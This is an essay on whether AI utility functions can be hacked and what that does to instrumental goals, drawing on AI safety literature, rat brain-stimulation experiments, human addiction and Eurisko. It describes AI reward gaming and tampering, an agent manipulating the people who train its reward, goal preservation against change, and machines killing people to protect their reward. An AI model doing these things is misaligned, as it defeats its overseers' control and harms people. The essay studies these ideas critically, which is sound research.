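# Utility function security and its consequences for instrumental goals

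## The argument that a utility function can be hacked

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Economists use utility functions to describe what a person or a firm prefers, and researchers in artificial intelligence use them to describe what a machine pursues. An agent, meaning anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, calculates the expected utility of each available action by multiplying the number for each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adding up the products. It then takes the action with the highest total. Utility function security concerns whether the function stays the same once the agent or someone else can alter it. Most of what an agent does serves its goal only indirectly, so a change to the goal may remove the reason for much of its other behaviour.

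A student takes an evening class because she wants to speak Spanish. Speaking Spanish is her terminal goal, meaning she pursues it for its own sake. Buying a dictionary, attending class and sleeping well the night before are instrumental goals, or subgoals, which she pursues only because they help her achieve another goal. The marks her school gives her are rewards, signals meant to track how well she is doing. The reward process is everything that produces a mark: the marking scheme, the exam paper she hands in, the teacher who reads it and the computer that stores the result.

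Suppose one student in a Spanish class wants to learn the language and another wants high marks. For most of the term nobody can tell them apart, since both study. Then someone leaves the password to the grade book lying around. The first student gains nothing from it, because a higher grade would not teach her any Spanish. She is a current-utility agent, one that judges every plan, including any plan to change itself, by the utility function it has now. The second student can use the password to get everything he wants within a minute. He is a reward-maximising agent, one that values the reward signal itself, however it comes about. A good part of the disagreement over hacked goals is about which of these two students an advanced machine would resemble.

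### Goals that most agents would share

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue the same few instrumental goals. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, called these shared goals drives, meaning tendencies that a sufficiently advanced system will show unless something explicitly counteracts them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the thesis its present name and discussed five such goals: survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Whatever an agent's goal is, the agent usually cannot advance it after it stops existing, and more money, energy or computing power helps with nearly any project.

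Goal preservation, the instrumental goal of keeping one's present utility function unchanged, is on the list for a similar reason. An agent will do more for its present goal in the future if it still has that goal then, so it has a reason now to prevent a change. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, called the utility function the "most precious part" of a system. In the earlier paper, Omohundro expected almost all systems to protect their way of measuring utility as well. Bostrom limited the argument to final goals, which bears directly on hacked goals. An intelligent agent changes its subgoals all the time as it learns, and the thesis gives it no reason to be attached to them.

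In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares found the early arguments for the thesis intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical", and set out to give them a mathematical form. *AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of Omohundro's claims, offers human beings as a counterexample. If a machine could have any motive that a person can have, then people should show the same drives, but people don't often try to become more rational, and some deliberately avoid it. This is evidence against the claim that "almost all agents" have these drives, but weaker evidence against a narrower claim about agents that actually compute expected utilities, since the assessment points out that people certainly don't.

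### Yampolskiy's question

In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, asked whether a machine's reward function would keep its integrity once the machine could access it. He started from wireheading, in which an agent triggers its own reward directly instead of achieving what the reward was meant to track. The word comes from 1950s experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains and lost interest in food. Yampolskiy treats "reward function" and "utility function" as two names for one thing, which blurs the difference between the two Spanish students.

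Yampolskiy calls what the wirehead obtains counterfeit utility, and he finds it throughout human life. Forgers print money without making anything worth buying. Students bribe teachers, copy from better students or break into the school's computer. Companies pay for favourable reviews or sell copies of expensive brands. He also counts sex with contraception, since pleasure in sex evolved because it led people to have children. In every example, he argues, people get the reward without the productive behaviour it was meant to encourage.

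The examples are less uniform than that. Contraception defeats a purpose that the people using it may never have had. A forger still needs paper, ink, a press, customers and some way of avoiding the police, so he has replaced one set of subgoals with another that may be just as laborious.

Yampolskiy collected eight scenarios of machine wireheading from the literature of the time. Much of that literature consisted of theoretical papers and online essays, because he knew of only two historical examples, both from a program called Eurisko.

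| Scenario | What the machine does | What happens to the rest of its activity |
|---|---|---|
| Direct stimulation | Imitates the press of its reward button, through its own circuits or through something in its surroundings | Some expect no more useful work; an attempt to take points away may provoke a dangerous defence |
| Overconsumption | Turns matter into memory so that it can store an ever larger reward total | Expands without limit |
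| Protecting the reward channel | Subdues or kills people who might reduce its reward | Turns to control over everyone else |
| Ontological crisis | Revises its picture of the world, so that the old function no longer fits; a clever agent might do this on purpose | Left open |
| Easier target | Swaps a demanding goal for simple actions, or for events that would happen anyway | Left open, though little would remain to do |
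| Reward loop | Repeats one simple action that pays at once | May never reach the terminal goal |
| Changing people | Alters human desires or bodies so that people are content with things as they are | Avoids the difficult work of making people happy |
| Reward inflation | Raises the points for an action from one to a million | Stops useful work and spends all its time on the weights |

The reward loop conflicts with the idea that a hacked agent loses its subgoals. In Yampolskiy's description, the machine gets stuck collecting partial reward for performing an instrumental goal over and over. He compares it to the people and scripts that gather points in online games all day. The machine keeps pursuing the subgoal after it has stopped pursuing the goal that the subgoal was meant to serve. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) makes the related point that an agent which has found an easy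 way to get high reward "won't be inclined to stop".

Yampolskiy concluded that wireheading remains unsolved for rational, self-improving optimisers above a certain capacity, meaning capable machines that rewrite their own programs to pursue a goal better. He did so despite reporting a majority opinion that such machines would refuse to wirehead because they would see the harm to their present goals. He claimed only that nobody had shown these machines to be safe, not that every one of them will hack itself.

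### Hacking, tampering and wireheading

The terms reward hacking, reward gaming and reward tampering overlap, and authors define them differently. Reward hacking is the broadest and means getting a high score in an unintended way, whether or not the agent interferes with the reward process. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) divides it into reward gaming, where the agent exploits a mistake in what the function rewards, and reward tampering, where the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward.

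An experiment in *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) illustrates the difference between gaming a reward and tampering with it. Learning agents in a small grid world had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They earned reward for finishing and for relieving artificial needs, including a need to grasp things. An agent that repeatedly drops the key and picks it up again is gaming the reward, because the reward process works as written but was poorly designed. Metoyer also gave some agents an action that set every need to zero. An agent that uses this action is tampering, because it changes the values that the reward function reads.

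This distinction is not always clear. A designer could write a function that penalises every kind of tampering, provided the function's description of the agent's situation includes the effects of tampering. Tampering would then be another behaviour that the function could score correctly or incorrectly, which is why *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) calls the distinction "somewhat imprecise".

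"Wireheading" is used even more loosely. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) uses it only for an agent that rewrites the source code of its reward function. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) uses it for any manipulation of how rewards are computed or observed, and Metoyer applies it to the action that resets the needs. The 2025 paper gives a practical reason to distinguish wireheading from reward hacking in general. When an agent games its reward, the designer needs to describe the task better. That doesn't help if the agent controls the measurement, so the designer then has to build the agent so that it can't reach the reward signal.

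### Four points of attack

The most obvious target is the utility function itself. *Causal Machine Learning* describes a toy world where an agent earns a point for each diamond it pushes to a goal area and loses a point for each rock. Tiles in the same world hold these two settings, and standing on a tile flips the sign of its setting. An agent that flips the setting for rocks now has a reason to push them, so it stays as active as before but pushes the wrong objects.

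A second way to hack a utility function is to corrupt its inputs without changing the function itself. If a student hands in somebody else's exam paper, the teacher may mark it correctly, but the mark doesn't measure the student's own work. A machine could do the same by interfering with its sensors or memory, or by building a simulated world in which it has already finished its task.

An agent can also increase its reward by influencing the people who supply it. Designers often train a reward function on human judgements because a good one is hard to write by hand. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes this danger as feedback tampering. The agent influences how people train or update the function, and in the extreme case gets them to install a version that always gives the maximum reward. Yampolskiy's scenario of a machine that redesigns human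 beings until they are easy to please is another example.

The last case, an attack by an outside enemy, is defined by who does the tampering rather than which part they tamper with, since an enemy may target the function, the inputs or the people. Yampolskiy raises it only at the end of his paper, where he compares military robots that an adversary hacks, infects with a virus, or captures and rewires to brainwashed prisoners of war. Whether the robot would have chosen the change does not matter here. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, imagined an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. The altered agent is not idle, and an enemy who reprograms a robot usually wants it to work hard for somebody else.

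### From a hacked goal to lost subgoals

As an argument about instrumental goals, the worry runs as follows.

1. An instrumental goal has value for an agent only so far as it helps to achieve the agent's terminal goal.
2. Tampering can satisfy the terminal goal without the work that those instrumental goals were for.
3. So after the tampering those instrumental goals have no value for the agent, and it stops pursuing them.

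The student who wants marks can illustrate how this is meant to work, with some invented numbers. Suppose a pass is worth 1 to him and a fail 0. Studying raises his chance of passing from 30 to 90 per cent, but the effort lowers his utility by 0.1, so studying is worth 0.6 minus 0.1, or 0.5. Once he gets into the grade book and can make a pass certain, studying no longer improves his chances. Its value drops to minus 0.1, so he doesn't study.

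But suppose the school discovers altered grades one time in five and then counts the real exam. Studying helps only when the alteration is discovered, so it adds 0.2 times 0.6, or 0.12. Subtracting 0.1 for the effort leaves 0.02, so studying is still slightly worthwhile. If he doesn't study, a way of hiding the alteration for good would raise his chance of a pass from 86 per cent to 100, a gain of 0.14 before subtracting the effort, so he now has more reason to learn about the school's computers than to learn Spanish. How much of his old behaviour remains depends on how reliable the tampering is, and unreliable tampering also creates new subgoals, such as learning how to hide it.

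Yampolskiy supplies material for this argument without setting it out in this form. He comes closest to its conclusion when he reports that "some believe" a system able to understand and change itself would no longer do anything "useful from our point of view", because it would produce its reward directly. He doesn't name anyone who holds this view. The phrase "from our point of view" matters, because a machine can do nothing useful for its owners and still be extremely active. Two entries later in the same list, he gives the opposite outcome, in which the machine subdues or kills people because they might reduce its reward. He doesn't say which outcome is more likely, so the paper isn't proof that hacked machines go idle.

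The premises also have problems. Premise 1 is true by definition, but the same thing can be both an end and a means. People eat and stay alive partly to pursue their projects and partly because they value being alive, and an agent built that way would keep protecting itself after its projects had lost their point. Premise 2 holds for the student who wants marks, but not for the one who wants to learn Spanish, because changing the grade book can't satisfy that terminal goal. Even for an agent that cares only about the signal, it is unclear what would satisfy the goal. Bostrom considers a machine whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep acquiring resources to recheck that there really are 32, as long as nothing else promised more expected utility.

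Even if a utility function can be hacked, some instrumental goals should survive the change, because instrumental convergence implies that some subgoals help with nearly any terminal goal. Omohundro's book lover may no longer need a library catalogue, but it still needs money and energy, and it still needs to stay switched on. Every subgoal would disappear only if the new function gave the same score whatever the agent did.

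An agent may also fail to pursue a subgoal that is still valuable. In Metoyer's main puzzle, agents with an action that resets their needs learned to reach the goal in 2 of 80 training runs, against 71 of 80 for agents without it. Metoyer calculated that an agent that never finishes the task can earn at most 0.75 in an episode, while on all 200 layouts checked some route to the goal earned more. The best of the routes he compared resets the needs once or twice and still fetches the key. The key had therefore kept its value, but the agents rarely learned to use it. This evidence comes from one learning method in small puzzles, reported in a single-author preprint, but it is a reason not to infer from behaviour alone that a subgoal has lost its value.

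A hacked goal can therefore change an agent's instrumental behaviour in three ways. The behaviour may fade, as it did in the rats that stopped eating. It may be redirected, when the agent keeps up the effort but for something else, like the forger or the agent that pushes rocks. Or it may grow, when the agent tries to keep the reward coming by seeking more safety, resources or control than its original task required. One case can show more than one of these changes. The machine that kills to protect its reward has stopped doing the work its owners wanted and defends itself more, so whether its subgoals have faded or grown depends on which subgoals one counts.

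## Rats and people whose reward system is stimulated directly

Rats that stopped eating are the best-known example of animals whose other behaviour declined once they could trigger their own reward. James Olds and Peter Milner began this line of research at McGill University in Montreal in the early 1950s. No rats starved in the first experiments, and in later ones they starved only under particular feeding schedules.

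### The first experiments

Olds and Milner came to study reward by accident. Norgren (2015) recalls in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* that they meant to place an electrode in a rat's midbrain, but Olds was new to the surgery and it ended up much further forward. Olds noticed that the rat tended to return to a corner where he had switched on the current. In his 1956 account, reprinted in HedWeb's *James Olds*, he says he could lead the animal to almost any spot in a box by giving it a small shock for each step in the right direction. The rat died before the tests were finished, and Olds and Milner could not recover its brain, so nobody knows exactly where the electrode was.

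In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, Olds and Milner (1954) then let the animals control the current. They implanted electrodes at various sites in the brains of 15 male rats and put each rat in a box with a large lever that sent current to its brain. A day's test consisted of three hours with the current available and half an hour without it. They divided the time into 30-second intervals and counted those in which the rat pressed the lever at least once. The percentages below come from SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, a set of revision notes for school students.

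| Electrode site | Rats | Intervals with a response, current on | Intervals with a response, current off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septal area | 4 | 75–92% | 6–21% |
| Mammillothalamic tract | 1 | 71% | 9% |
| Cingulate cortex | 2 | 36–37% | 9–10% |
| Tegmentum | 2 | 2–77% | 1–81% |
| Hippocampus | 1 | 11% | 14% |
| Corpus callosum | 1 | 6% | 3% |
| Caudate nucleus | 1 | 4% | 4% |
| Medial lemniscus | 1 | 0% | 4% |
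| Medial geniculate | 2 | 0% | 21–31% |

The septal area lies near the middle of the brain, just above the hypothalamus. Olds and Milner called their control over these rats "extreme, possibly exceeding that exercised by any other reward" (quoted in NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*). That control ended quickly when the reward stopped. The first rat in Olds's lever box pressed the lever about once every five seconds for half an hour. After he cut the current, it pressed about seven more times and went to sleep.

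One press in half a minute counted the same as thirty, so these percentages don't show how fast the rats pressed. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) gives hourly rates. Each shock lasted half a second at most, and the rat had to release the pedal and step on it again to get another. A rat that got nothing for pressing stepped on the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, because the pedal was where the animal looked out of the box, and five times an hour or less after that. Rats with an electrode in the rear of the hypothalamus commonly pressed 5,000 times an hour, and stimulating one region of the midbrain produced 7,000 presses an hour, nearly two a second.

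Stimulating much of the brain did not have this effect. In an early survey of 76 electrode sites, rats worked for the current at 36 and avoided it at 11, and it had no effect on their motivation at the other 29. *Positive reinforcement induced by intracerebral stimulation in the monkey* (Bursten and Delgado, 1958) extended the work to monkeys.

### What rats gave up for stimulation

Olds's colleagues doubted at first that the rats were seeking anything. They thought a large, excited animal in a small box might press the big lever by accident, or that the current might leave something like an itch that the next press relieved. In Caltech's *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*, Olds recounts how he answered them with maze experiments. Rats learned to run to a goal where the only reward was brain stimulation, and they made fewer errors from one trial to the next. They also ran well on the first trial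 of the morning, a day after their last shock, by which time any itch should have faded.

To measure how much the rats wanted the current, Olds put a pedal at each end of a box with an electrified floor grid between them. A rat could stimulate itself three times at one pedal, then had to cross the grid to get three more at the other. Well-fed rats running for stimulation tolerated far more painful shocks than rats running for food after a day without eating. In 1958 Olds estimated that in some animals the drive for stimulation was at least twice as strong as a day's hunger. The later Caltech article reports that the rats tolerated four times the shock that hungry rats did.

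The rats would also work for access to the stimulation. Olds mentions animals that pressed one pedal up to 100 times to get at a second pedal that delivered the current. Pliskoff, Wright and Hawkins (1965), in *Brain stimulation as a reinforcer*, used this arrangement in a set of experiments, with a fixed lever that brought out a second, retractable one. Pressing the fixed lever did not itself stimulate the rat's brain, so it was a subgoal that existed only because of the tampering.

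Rats also chose stimulation over food when they were hungry. Olds starved one rat for 24 hours and put it in a T-shaped maze with mash at the end of both arms and stimulation halfway along the right one. Every time, the rat ran to the halfway point and stopped there. Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, studied how often deprived rats would press a bar for food when stimulation was also available. Olds describes an experiment of this kind in which rats had 45 minutes a day to obtain food, just enough for a healthy diet. When he added a pedal for stimulation, they gave up food almost completely, and he writes that they would have died if the experimenter had not stepped in.

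### Sleep, death and tolerance

Yampolskiy writes that self-stimulation made the rats lose all interest in sex, sleep, food and water and led to their early death. He cites Olds and Milner's 1954 paper for the experiments, but it could not have shown this. Those rats spent only a few hours a day in the box and could eat and drink normally outside it, and Olds and Milner killed them afterwards to find out where the electrodes were.

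For food, the claim holds when a rat has to choose between eating and stimulation during a short daily session. But when Valenstein and Beer (1964), in *Continuous Opportunity for Reinforcing Brain Stimulation*, gave rats access to both around the clock for weeks, the animals ate enough to maintain their weight. *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* reports a different kind of test, in which researchers stimulated the medial forebrain bundle, a large tract of nerve fibres that passes through the hypothalamus, without a break for up to six weeks. The rats lost weight at first, stabilised within one to three weeks and then gained weight with the current still on. The researchers conclude that this refutes the old idea that such stimulation overrides the need to eat. Their conclusion is too strong, because the rats received the current whatever they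 did and never had to choose between it and a meal. The experiment does show that the current doesn't destroy appetite by itself.

Stimulation at some sites increases appetite. One of Olds's rats ate almost 50 per cent more while receiving stimulation that it would also work for. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) reports that every animal that ate in response to stimulation also stimulated itself at a high rate. Hunger and sex hormones also affected how much the stimulation was worth to some rats, which would be odd if it had replaced their ordinary drives. At one low current, a rat pressed three times as often when it was hungry as when it was full. Another rat, which Olds had castrated, ignored even a strong current when its male hormones were low but worked for a weak one after an injection of testosterone.

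The rats also slept. One rat with an electrode in its hypothalamus pressed the lever more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, then slept and resumed at the same rate when it woke.

Yampolskiy has better support for his claim that direct stimulation, unlike drugs or sex, doesn't produce tolerance, the need for a larger dose to get the same effect. One of Olds's rats reached its full rate of pressing at the same very low current every day for eight months. Other animals kept up their rates for months when they had an hour a day. Yampolskiy's further claim that the appetite for pure pleasure appears insatiable is wrong for some electrode sites. A rat with a septal electrode pressed 1,000 times an hour when it had one hour a day, but only 1,000 times in total when it had 24 hours. Its appetite returned the next day.

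His contrast with drugs is also less clear than he suggests, because tolerance to one effect of a drug need not mean tolerance to all of them. Morphine makes rats more responsive to rewarding stimulation, and *Heroin and its metabolites* cites work that found no tolerance to this effect after several weeks of intermittent, increasing doses.

### Electrodes in human patients

Yampolskiy cites Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, on human wireheading. *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (Heath, 1963) describes two men who carried stimulators with buttons connected to different parts of their brains. One had narcolepsy, which made him fall asleep suddenly during the day. He mostly used the button that stimulated his septal region, which he said felt like building up to an orgasm that never came. It also kept him awake, and he was able to take a part-time job in a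 nightclub while wearing the device. The other man had epilepsy, and the button he pressed most often made him feel that he was about to recover a memory. It gave him no pleasure, and he grew irritated because he couldn't recall the memory.

Neither man resembles a starving rat, and the first used his stimulator to do more of what he already wanted. *Septal Stimulation for the Initiation of Heterosexual Behavior in a Homosexual Male* (Moan and Heath, 1972) describes a later patient who comes closer to the popular picture. This young man pressed his button more than a thousand times in a three-hour session and protested when the staff took it away. The treatment was meant to change his sexual orientation, and the researchers arranged for a prostitute to have sex with him in the laboratory.

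Critics objected to far more than that episode. Over many years, Heath's team put electrodes deep into psychiatric patients' brains, risking infection and bleeding, with doubtful consent and little evidence of lasting benefit. In *The Tulane Electrical Brain Stimulation Program* (2000), the psychologist Alan Baumeister argued that the work was hard to justify even by the standards of its time. The science is also open to objection, because the team studied few patients without proper controls, and the patients reported their feelings to Heath, on whom they depended for treatment. Olds was more favourable to the human work in general. In the Caltech article he calls patients' reports "often confused" but consistently positive, without giving figures.

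*Compulsive Thalamic Self-Stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes the clearest human parallel to the rats. Surgeons had implanted an electrode in a woman's thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to relieve chronic pain. The stimulation also produced erotic sensations. At worst, she used it all day, neglecting her hygiene and her family, and developed a sore on the finger that turned the dial. She tampered with the device to get a stronger current. Several times she begged her family to limit her access to it, then demanded it back. Her doctors published the case because it was unusual among patients with such devices, so it shows only that stimulation can have this effect, not that it usually does.

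Surgeons now stimulate the medial forebrain bundle to treat severe depression that other treatments have not relieved. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* (Pallikaras and Shizgal, 2022) reviews several studies in which a substantial proportion of patients improved quickly and stayed better for a long time. In some published cases, depression returned soon after stimulation stopped and lifted again when stimulation resumed. Longer controlled trials have not yet found a clear difference between real and sham stimulation. If the effect is real, it is close to the opposite of wireheading as people usually imagine it, because a depressed person who recovers takes up ordinary aims again. Yampolskiy quotes an anonymous suggestion that wireheads might be more active and productive than other people. Unlike the rats, the depression patients have no lever to press, because their current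 runs in the background.

### Wanting and liking

A rat that presses a lever 5,000 times an hour to stimulate its reward system is motivated to press, but the pressing doesn't show that it enjoys the stimulation. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has argued since the late 1980s that wanting and liking are separate processes. Liking is the pleasure of having something, and wanting is the pull towards it, which normally goes with liking but can occur without it. Lever pressing is therefore not enough to support the belief, reported by Yampolskiy, that direct stimulation is the most pleasurable experience possible.

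Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, and Berridge used these reactions to measure liking. In *What Psychological Process Mediates Feeding Evoked by Electrical Stimulation of the Lateral Hypothalamus?*, Berridge and Valenstein (1991) stimulated a brain site where current made rats eat more. The rats' faces showed no more pleasure at the taste of sugar during stimulation and, if anything, showed more dislike. Damage to the brain's dopamine system has nearly the reverse effect. Dopamine is a chemical messenger with a central part in motivation. *What Is the Role of Dopamine in Reward?* (Berridge and Robinson, 1998) reports that rats that had lost almost all their dopamine would not seek food but still licked their lips at sugar.

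The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp similarly thought that the medial forebrain bundle is the core of a "SEEKING" system, which produces eager anticipation and is separate from whatever produces enjoyment. Pallikaras and Shizgal point out that depressed patients rate sugar solutions about as pleasant as other people do, yet are less willing to make an effort for a reward. In experiments by Warren Roberts that Olds describes, some animals worked to turn the current on and then worked to turn it off again, which suggests that they did not feel only pleasure. Olds thought that the current at such sites excited opposed sets of nerve cells at once.

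The distinction affects whether a stimulated brain is a good example of a hacked utility function. If the current produces the same feeling of success that food or sex would, the animal's values are unchanged, and the electrode has corrupted the information that reaches them. Yampolskiy's phrase "counterfeit utility" fits that case well. But if the current makes the animal want more stimulation without making it feel any better, the animal isn't getting even counterfeit utility, and it may be working hard for something it doesn't like at all.

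The woman in the pain clinic is a more complicated case because she also had an opinion about what was good for her. When she asked her family to take the stimulator away, that opinion conflicted with her strongest desire. An economist inferring her utility function from her behaviour would conclude that she ranked stimulation above her family on some days and below them on others. It seems more accurate to say that the electrode affected one of several systems that guide a person's choices, and that people have no single utility function to hack.

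Another difficulty with treating reward as a measure of success is that rats don't pursue nutrition as such, though nutrition is presumably why they evolved an appetite. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* reviews experiments in which rats could press a bar to send food directly into their stomachs. In some of these, the rats didn't learn to press the bar until the same food came with a mouthful of something sweet. Even without an electrode, then, a rat pursues tastes, smells and other signs that usually go with staying alive, so the electrode doesn't divert it from the goal of staying alive.

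### Drugs and the effort to get them

Yampolskiy calls drugs, from caffeine to heroin, the classic form of human wireheading. Addiction narrows people's aims, and they drop friends, hobbies and jobs that now matter less to them than the drug. In *The Neural Basis of Drug Craving*, Robinson and Berridge (1993) argue that this happens because repeated use makes the wanting system more sensitive to the drug and its cues, so that a person can want the drug more and more while enjoying it less.

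Heroin users can't get the drug by pressing a lever, so they have to plan how to get it and pay for it. Preble and Casey (1969), in *Taking Care of Business*, found that users in New York were busy all week raising money, finding sellers, judging quality and avoiding arrest. Many of these tasks require skills that any small trader needs, and the paper rejected the view that users were escaping from life into passivity. Cash and contacts are at least as useful to a heroin user as they were before he took the drug.

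Treatment for Parkinson's disease can alter a patient's reward system without the patient choosing it. Patients lose dopamine-producing cells, so doctors often prescribe dopamine agonists, drugs that activate the brain's dopamine receptors, to help them move. Some patients who had never gambled much begin to gamble away their savings. Others shop, eat or seek sex compulsively.

The largest early survey was the DOMINION study, which Weintraub and colleagues (2010) published as *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease*. They assessed 3,090 patients once each, at 46 clinics in the United States and Canada, for the four kinds of behaviour, and found that 13.6 per cent had at least one. Compulsive buying affected 5.7 per cent of patients, problem gambling 5.0 per cent, binge eating 4.3 per cent and compulsive sexual behaviour 3.5 per cent, with some patients having more than one. Among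 patients taking a dopamine agonist, 17.1 per cent had at least one of the behaviours, compared with 6.9 per cent of the rest.

A single assessment can't establish what came first. Corvol and colleagues (2018), in *Longitudinal Analysis of Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease*, followed French patients for up to five years. They estimated that about 52 per cent of those who had ever taken an agonist would develop an impulse control disorder within five years, against 12 per cent of those who never had. The disorders gradually resolved after patients stopped the drug. Neither study assigned the drugs at random, and the French figures are higher partly because they count anyone who had a problem at any point over several years. Still, doctors have seen the same compulsions in people who take these drugs for restless legs and don't have Parkinson's, so the disease itself is an unlikely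 explanation.

These patients stayed active. A man who starts gambling at 65 needs money, transport and often an excuse to give his wife, and he may pursue all of them with more energy than he had for anything the year before. The drug changed what he wanted, and he used his other abilities to pursue the new aim.

### Why some people resist

Most people never become addicted to anything stronger than coffee, and most patients on dopamine agonists in the DOMINION study had no compulsion when the researchers assessed them. Yampolskiy needs to explain why most people don't develop an addiction or compulsion and why some do. He is considering the argument that intelligent machines would refuse to wirehead, and the obvious objection is that some intelligent people don't refuse.

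He answers that people have no explicit reward function and choose their goals arbitrarily. Someone without a real goal has no reason not to wirehead, so for that person it is as valid an activity as any other. Someone with a goal they would not give up for anything is "essentially wirehead proof", and he gives Gandhi and Mother Teresa as examples. Between these extremes, he says, the risk falls as commitment rises. He adds that people take fewer drugs once they have a child to look after. He also says that people who have achieved a great ambition, such as fame, often turn to drugs, and that people who lose a great goal, for instance through the death of a child, are more at risk too.

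Brian Tomasik (2014) argues instead that people refuse a machine that would make them perfectly happy because they have something like a utility function, and their own happiness is only one part of it. He defines a parent's utility as the parent's happiness plus half the happiness of each of two children. Suppose, with invented figures, that everyone's happiness is 10, so the parent's utility is 10 plus 5 plus 5, or 20. If the parent's absence would reduce each child's happiness to 4, the parent's utility in the machine would be the parent's own happiness plus 4. The parent should therefore refuse a machine that offers a happiness of 15, for a total of 19, and accept one that offers 17, for a total of 21.

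On this account, commitment protects people only until the reward is large enough, which agrees with Yampolskiy's remark that uncommitted people would give up any goal for a large enough reward. Tomasik and Yampolskiy disagree about where the protection comes from. Tomasik attributes it to what people already value, which requires no explicit formula. Yampolskiy infers that people have no real goal because they have no explicit utility function, which doesn't follow. For example, a mother may have no doubt that her child comes first even if she could not write down her utility function.

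Yampolskiy's evidence is thin. He cites Kanazawa and Hellberg's *Intelligence and Substance Use* (2010), which used long-running surveys in Britain and the United States, as showing that smarter people are more likely to experiment with drugs. He says this directly supports his argument, because an intelligent agent without a set goal will explore more. In the surveys, more intelligent children in both countries grew up to drink more alcohol, but intelligence was linked to illegal drug use only in Britain and to tobacco use only in the United States. A link between intelligence and drug use also doesn't show that the drug users lacked goals, as his argument requires, or that people who try a drug will give up everything else for it. Kanazawa and Hellberg proposed a different explanation, that intelligent people are more drawn to things that did not exist in our evolutionary past.

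Yampolskiy also says that people who are "not fully intellectually developed", such as children and teenagers, are more likely to wirehead. So on his account, both high intelligence and undeveloped intelligence raise the risk. He could reconcile these claims by saying that clever adults explore while teenagers lack self-control, but then the explanation would no longer be commitment.

The examples of Gandhi and Mother Teresa have a different weakness. The claim that people are wirehead-proof if they have a goal they would not give up for anything is true by definition, because any committed person who becomes an addict can be said not to have been committed enough. Testing the claim would require measuring commitment beforehand. Parkinson's clinics would be a good place to do this, because patients there don't take the drug for a thrill. Researchers could ask patients about their devotion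 to their families, faith or work before the first prescription, then count the compulsions that appear later. If devoted patients developed compulsions as often as others with the same dose and medical history, that would be strong evidence against the idea that commitment makes people nearly wirehead-proof.

DOMINION provides a very weak test of this kind, since unmarried patients were more likely to have a compulsion. A spouse may give a patient a reason to resist, or may notice gambling losses on the bank statements. The gambling may also have ended some patients' marriages.

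Commitment probably helps people refuse a first dose, for a similar reason that Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill. It may help much less once something has altered the system that produces their desires. The woman with the thalamic stimulator could not stop adjusting the dial, even though she seems to have cared about her family throughout.

Other people's control over access may matter as much as anyone's character. Yampolskiy lists laws against drugs, religious rules, counselling and rehabilitation among society's defences against wireheading, and expects surveillance to be added. The most striking evidence that surroundings matter comes from American soldiers who used heroin in Vietnam. The sociologist Lee Robins followed them after the war and found that about a fifth of the enlisted men had become addicted there, where the drug was cheap and pure. Only about 5 per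 cent of those men were addicted again during their first year at home. Heroin was harder to get in America, and using it was more dangerous and less acceptable. But the men also returned to their families and ordinary lives, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the effect came from restraint and how much from having something better to do.

### What happened to the subgoals

In people, tampering with the reward system has mostly redirected instrumental behaviour. Heroin users and Parkinson's patients who gamble keep planning, travelling and raising money, often with great persistence, while the jobs and friendships that served their former aims suffer. Instrumental behaviour declined most in the woman who could obtain her reward with almost no effort, but even she acquired a new subgoal, to get more current from the device. The narcoleptic in the nightclub fits neither pattern,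 since stimulation helped him pursue a life he already wanted.

How hard the reward is to get seems to explain much of the difference. A rat with the pedal within reach does little except press it, but the same rat will learn a maze or cross a painful grid to reach it if the pedal is somewhere else.

Price doesn't explain why a rat would starve, though. Food is instrumentally useful to a rat that wants to keep stimulating itself, because it has to stay alive to press the pedal. In the experiment with 45 minutes a day, a rat that never ate and survived for ten days would get 450 minutes of stimulation in its life. A rat that ate for 30 minutes a day and pressed for 15 would reach the same total after 30 days, and could add to it for the rest of its life. An agent that maximised its reward over the long run would therefore eat. The starving rats neglected a subgoal that had kept its value,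 presumably because they responded to the immediate reward and could not work out how much stimulation they would lose by starving. This makes them weak evidence about what an agent that can plan a month ahead would do with the same pedal.

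## Eurisko, a program that rewrote its own standards

Eurisko, a computer program, could change the rules it used to judge its own work, whereas a rat in Olds's box could not redesign its own brain. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, conceived it in 1976 and was still developing it in the early 1980s. Yampolskiy's only two historical examples of machine wireheading come from this program. In one, Eurisko stopped working for the night. In the other, it kept working while one of its rules took credit for discoveries that other rules had made.

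### Rules that could change other rules

Eurisko grew out of an earlier program called AM (Automated Mathematician), which Lenat wrote for his doctorate. AM explored mathematics using heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as trying a more general version of any concept that has few examples. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports that AM started with 115 ideas from set theory and reached arithmetic and prime numbers. After about 200 discoveries, the share of its new concepts that were good fell from 62.5 per cent to less than 10. Lenat concluded that rules written for sets did not suit numbers, and that a program would have to invent new heuristics as it went along.

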